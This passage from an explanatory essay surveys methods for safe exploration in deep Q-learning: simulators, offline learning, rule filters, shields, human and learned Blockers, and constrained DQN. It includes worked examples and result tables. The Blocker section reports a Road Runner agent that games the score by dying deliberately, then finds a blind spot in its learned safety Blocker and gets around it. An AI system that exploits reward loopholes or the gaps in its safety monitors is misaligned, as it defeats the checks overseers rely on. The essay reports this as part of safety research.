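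This approach is vulnerable to any difference between the simulator and reality. In the cliff walk, if the simulator leaves out the wind, Q-learning learns to walk along the edge, which is safe for a greedy agent in that simulator. If real gusts have a 1% chance of pushing the agent down a square on each of the ten squares above the cliff, it falls in about 10% of crossings. If the simulator had included the gusts, they would have lowered the average return along the edge by about 10 points, and Q-learning would have learned to walk a row higher, which lowers the return by only 2 points.

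For the balloons, the main uncertainty was the wind. A balloon can measure the wind only at its own height and has to rely on forecasts for the rest. Osprey reports in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that the team added random noise to the wind data so that training would cover the range of plausible winds, which is the same remedy as adding gusts to the cliff walk. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presents a public simulator that also adds noise to its winds. The researchers fine-tuned the network for 14 million steps in this simulator before releasing the controller with it, so they did not rely on direct transfer even between two simulations of the same task.

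Osprey warns that the controller might do worse elsewhere, because the winds above the equator are unusually varied and a disturbance during the trial probably helped. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the average time within 50 km as only about 55%. Q-learning also may not be the best method for station-keeping. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that a planner using a simplified model of the balloon and winds spent up to 24% more time in range than Loon's controller in the public simulator.

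I think the flights are good evidence that action values learned in simulation can work in the real world. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a bad decision usually just lets the balloon drift away for a while, and Loon added a separate safety layer around the network. Simulation is least reliable where people are involved. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody can simulate human behaviour accurately enough for many tasks, and that these are the most safety-critical ones.

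### Learning only from records

If no good simulator exists, there may still be records of how people or older controllers did the task. *Offline* Q-learning fills the replay memory with these records and never adds to it. The agent takes no actions while it learns, so it does no harm during training.

DQN's update works badly on such data because the target includes a maximum over all actions, including those that nobody in the records took. Suppose the records contain one action in a given state, correctly valued at 5. The other 17 are all worth 4, but with no data on them, the network's estimates are off by anything between −2 and 2. The chance that at least one of them comes out above 5 is

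1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99%

On average, the highest of the 17 values is about 5.8. The greedy agent therefore picks an action with no supporting data, and the inflated value also enters the target for the preceding state. Taking the maximum causes overestimation in ordinary DQN too, but there the agent soon tries the overrated action and learns its actual value, which an offline agent cannot do.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. Its usual form for discrete actions adds a penalty to the loss:

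c × [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The sum is over all actions, and c sets how cautious the method is. Suppose a recorded action has a value of 5 and an unrecorded one has 7. The bracket is then 7.13 − 5 = 2.13, and a gradient step lowers the 7 and raises the 5, with a gradient of size 0.88c for each. The ordinary Q-learning error moves the recorded action's value back towards its target, but nothing raises the unrecorded action's value again, so it ends up lower even if that action really is better.

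*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) is more direct and considers only actions that resemble the recorded ones. Neither method accounts for danger. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) points out that the records may themselves include unsafe states, and that the learned policy may reach others.

It is also unclear whether offline Q-learning beats simple imitation. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten offline methods on 114 recorded datasets. On Atari, with 100,000 recorded states per game, the best method copied the actions in the best-scoring episodes. Copying all the episodes came second and CQL third, far ahead of BCQ. In continuous control, CQL came last. Omi and colleagues suspected a fault in their own implementation, but the original code did about as badly. They also found that tuning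 often changed which method looked best.

Medicine is an obvious use for offline learning, but the results are hard to check. Suppose a hospital learns a dosing rule from the records of 10,000 patients, each of whom needed ten decisions. If the doctors chose the dose the rule recommends half the time, only one patient in 1,024 received the recommended dose all ten times, leaving about ten patients on whom to judge the rule. Methods that reweight partial matches use more of the records but depend on assumptions about the rest.

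The records can also mislead. If doctors give the highest dose to the sickest patients, that dose will seem to cause deaths unless the records include everything the doctors used to judge how sick the patients were. Adding more records that lack the same information doesn't correct the error.

The hospital also can't tune its method the way Omi and colleagues did. They tried around 200 settings for most combinations of method and data set, and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes in the actual task. They mention an alternative, fitted Q evaluation, which can often rank policies without running them, but its estimates come from the same records.

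### Removing unsafe actions by rule

An agent that has to learn on the real system can exclude unsafe actions. *Don't do it* uses safe epsilon-greedy, which checks actions against hand-written rules about nearby objects. For example, one rule in Freeway forbids moving up when a car is directly above.

The method comes in two versions. *Guided exploration* checks only the random actions, so the agent can still walk into a car greedily. *Full guidance* checks the greedy action too and replaces it with a random safe one if it breaks a rule. These are the best scores during 25,000 episodes of training, with agents that read the game's memory or a list of objects instead of the screen:

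| Game | DQN | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad (a simple test game) | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The safety rules didn't lower scores here, but in the games chosen, staying alive is most of the skill. The agents also died less often in every game, though in some the difference was small. The rules cover only one step ahead, and by the time a ghost is next to Ms. Pac-Man, it may be too late to escape. If every action breaks a rule, the agent can pick any of them.

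### Shields

A *shield* looks further ahead by using a model of what each action can lead to. The standard calculation works backwards from the states that must never occur:

1. Mark those states as unsafe.
2. Mark any other state as unsafe if every action in it could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new state qualifies.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that can't lead to an unsafe state.

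For example, suppose a car is moving at 3 squares per step, with 4 free squares between it and a wall. At each step it can speed up by 1, hold its speed or slow down by 1 before it moves. A rule that checks only the next move allows all three, because even at speed 4 the car doesn't hit the wall. But if the car holds its speed, it has one free square left, and even if it then brakes, it moves 2 squares and crashes. The shield therefore allows only braking.

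The model must list everything that could happen, but it doesn't need rewards or exact probabilities. If the list is complete and the agent starts in a safe state, the agent can explore forever without reaching a forbidden one. This is the strongest guarantee of any method here, but it depends entirely on the model, and the calculation will be wrong if the model leaves out a patch of ice, for example. Large problems also have too many states to work through, so a program may have to search a few steps ahead during play instead.

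*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) tested such a search in Pommerman, a game in which players attack each other with bombs. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player drops it, and a player who explores at random often dies from their own bomb. Learning agents therefore often learn never to drop one, so they can't attack. No one-step rule can solve this, because whether dropping a bomb is safe depends on whether the player then gets away.

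Kartal and colleagues had a planner choose the moves in some of the parallel games, using about 100 short simulated continuations per move. The network learned to imitate the planner while also learning from rewards. It learned faster and played better than without the planner. The planner wasn't a strict shield, because agents in the other games still explored unprotected and its random continuations could miss a danger. The method also needed a simulator, and if one is accurate enough for planning, the agent could do its risky exploration there instead of in the real environment.

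### Letting a person block actions

People can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write a rule for it. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play slowed-down Atari games and block any catastrophic action before it reached the game. The system then substituted a safe action and penalised the agent. After about four and a half hours, a second network, the *Blocker*, learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently.

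The researchers chose what would count as a catastrophe in each game:

| Game | Learning method | Catastrophe | Outcome with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C (an actor-critic method) | Moving the paddle close to the bottom | None |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | A3C | Losing a life on level 1 | 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, blocking reduced the catastrophe rate from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames, but did not make the game safe.

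An earlier Blocker failed in Road Runner. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating part of level 1, which is easier than level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner to be caught. The Blocker didn't prevent this, probably because its training data contained too few examples of that position, and the death rate climbed almost to the unsupervised level. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A blocker with a small blind spot may therefore look reliable for a long time before an agent that gains from the blind spot finds it.

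The Blocker also has to stay on. In a comparison without blocking, the agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe but never stopped causing them. Even the protected agent still attempted catastrophes in about 1.2% of episodes after it had mastered Pong. Making it always choose its most probable action didn't help (it attempted them in 7.9% of episodes), but when the researchers also switched off learning, the attempts stopped. This suggests the same forgetting that intrinsic fear was meant to prevent.

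The human labour is the bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, that was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The factor of 166 was small only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, attempts became about 600 times rarer, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, with walking off a ledge as the catastrophe, the watching time is estimated at a year or more, because agents take so long to reach all the rooms with ledges.

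Blocking also works only if the person can react in time and a last-moment correction is enough. The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that met both conditions.

A Q-learning agent can also learn from the corrections. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. The resulting transitions go into a Double DQN's replay memory, and the network learns from them even though it didn't choose the actions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), people who supervise learning robots generally still watch them, decide when to step in and supply the corrections themselves. The paper's system trains a second agent to do these jobs but keeps a person as a backup.

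### A safety margin based on the network's errors

An agent can also learn where a limit lies while keeping some distance from it. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) adds a second network, D, which estimates how far the agent will exceed a limit from now on if it acts as safely as possible after the current action. The agent chooses both random and greedy actions only from those with D(s, a) ≤ 0. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest D.

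To keep the agent from having to break the limit to learn about it, the method moves the limit inwards by a margin q. Training charges D a cost of

max(0, g(s, a) + q)

where g is the amount by which the action exceeds the real limit. With a limit of 3.6 volts and q = 0.05, the cost starts at 3.55 volts, so the network gets its warnings while the battery is still safe.

The margin depends on how wrong D has recently been. The method collects the errors from D's updates and then allows for the possibility that the true errors are distributed differently. It considers every distribution within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of the recorded one, meaning the least amount of probability, multiplied by how far it has to move, that turns one distribution into the other. It sets q large enough for the worst of these. With the researchers' settings and n recorded errors, the distance allowed is

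0.2 × √( (2/n) × ln 50 )

This is about 0.056 for 100 errors and 0.0056 for 10,000. The margin shrinks as data accumulate and the network improves, and the agent moves closer to the real limit.

The agent had to charge a simulated lithium-ion battery quickly from 20% to 70% without exceeding 3.6 volts. It explored with ε = 0.2 and an allowed violation rate of 2%. Over ten runs, it exceeded the limit in 3 of 240 exploratory episodes, or 1.25%. An ordinary DQN with a penalty for excess voltage kept exceeding the limit, and six of its ten runs ended with a policy that applied no current.

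The 240 episodes exclude the first episode of each run, when D knows nothing and the agent acts more or less at random. If the harm is irreversible, that episode matters most. Kandel and Moura also acknowledge that the 2% guarantee holds only under ideal conditions, because the errors in D's updates aren't exactly the errors in its predictions. Three violations are also too few to confirm the rate. If the true rate were 3%, an experiment of this size would still produce three or fewer about 7% of the time.

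### Starting from behaviour that is already safe

Safe-Support Q-learning, which Lim and colleagues published in April 2026, collects data only with a policy that is assumed to be safe. The policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must be random enough to try different safe actions. It can come from hand-written rules, an existing controller or a set of safe records.

The difficulty is the same as in offline learning: the agent never sees an unsafe action, so the maximum may overrate it. The method therefore replaces the maximum in the target:

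target = r + γλ ln Σ b(a′) exp( Q(s′, a′)/λ )

Here b(a′) is the probability of action a′ under the safe policy, mixed with a small share of the uniform distribution so that no probability is zero. This mixing is used only in the calculation and doesn't change the actions the agent takes while collecting data. When λ is very small, the logarithmic term approaches the ordinary maximum, and when λ is large, it approaches the average under the safe policy.

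Suppose the safe policy always takes an action worth 5, and the network wrongly values an untried action at 7. After mixing, the probabilities are 0.995 and 0.005. With λ = 1, the value used in the target is

ln(0.995 × e⁵ + 0.005 × e⁷) ≈ 5.03

instead of the 7 that DQN would use. With λ = 0.1, it is 6.47, and most of the protection is gone.

After training, the policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to b(a) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). In this example, it would take the untried action 3.6% of the time with λ = 1 and almost always with λ = 0.1. So safe data don't guarantee a safe policy, and the risk depends on λ and on how wrong the values are.

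Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes, it learned a better policy than the one that supplied the data, and did so faster than ordinary Q-learning on the same data. In Cart-Pole, they counted a pole angle above 9° as unsafe, although the episode continues up to 12°. With two discrete actions, their method reached the best possible score, while most of the other methods, including DQN and CQL, learned poorly or erratically. With continuous forces, it learned steadily in two settings but was too cautious and scored poorly in two more restricted settings, probably because its estimate of the safe policy was imperfect.

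The paper measured safety by the average of the largest pole angles and didn't report how often the agent passed 9°. It acknowledges that in practice the method allows a small probability of unsafe states. A policy learned from safe records can stray outside them, so the paper uses that version only offline. To learn without unsafe exploration, as the title describes, the method needs an existing controller that is safe but still varied enough to learn from.

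### Guarantees and prior knowledge

| Method | Needed beforehand | Guarantee on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, then greedy play | A simulator that includes the dangers | None beyond the simulator's accuracy |
| Conservative Q-learning | Records of reasonable behaviour | No new harm while learning, none afterwards |
| Safe epsilon-greedy | Rules and the positions of objects | No action that breaks a rule, if full guidance finds a safe alternative |
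| Shield | Every possible outcome of each action | No forbidden state, if the model is complete |
| Human and Blocker | A person who sees danger in time | None once the Blocker takes over |
| Wasserstein constraint | A measurable limit, and a first episode that may exceed it | A chosen violation rate, under ideal conditions |
| Safe-Support Q-learning | A varied policy that is already safe | No unsafe state while learning, if that policy really is safe |

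Of these methods, only a shield and Safe-Support Q-learning can rule out unsafe states during learning on the real system, and both require someone to have solved the safety problem first. The Wasserstein method requires much less but leaves the first episode unprotected. For a task where a single mistake is unacceptable, I would trust a simple, complete model of the danger more than any learned safeguard, even if the model forbids many harmless actions.

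DQN's short list of actions helps here because a program can check each of the 18 joystick actions before every decision, whether the check is a rule, a shield, a Blocker or D. Checking the seven-joint arm's 2,187 combinations is slower but still possible. Checking each joint separately would not be enough, because two movements that are safe alone can cause a collision when combined. With continuous actions, there is no complete list to check. Safe-Support Q-learning, for example, can compute its target exactly for discrete actions but has to estimate it from a sample of continuous ones.

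Filtering works only if the agent has at least one safe action in every state it can reach. A short list of actions may not provide one, for example when a robot can only push its joints at full force in one direction or the other.
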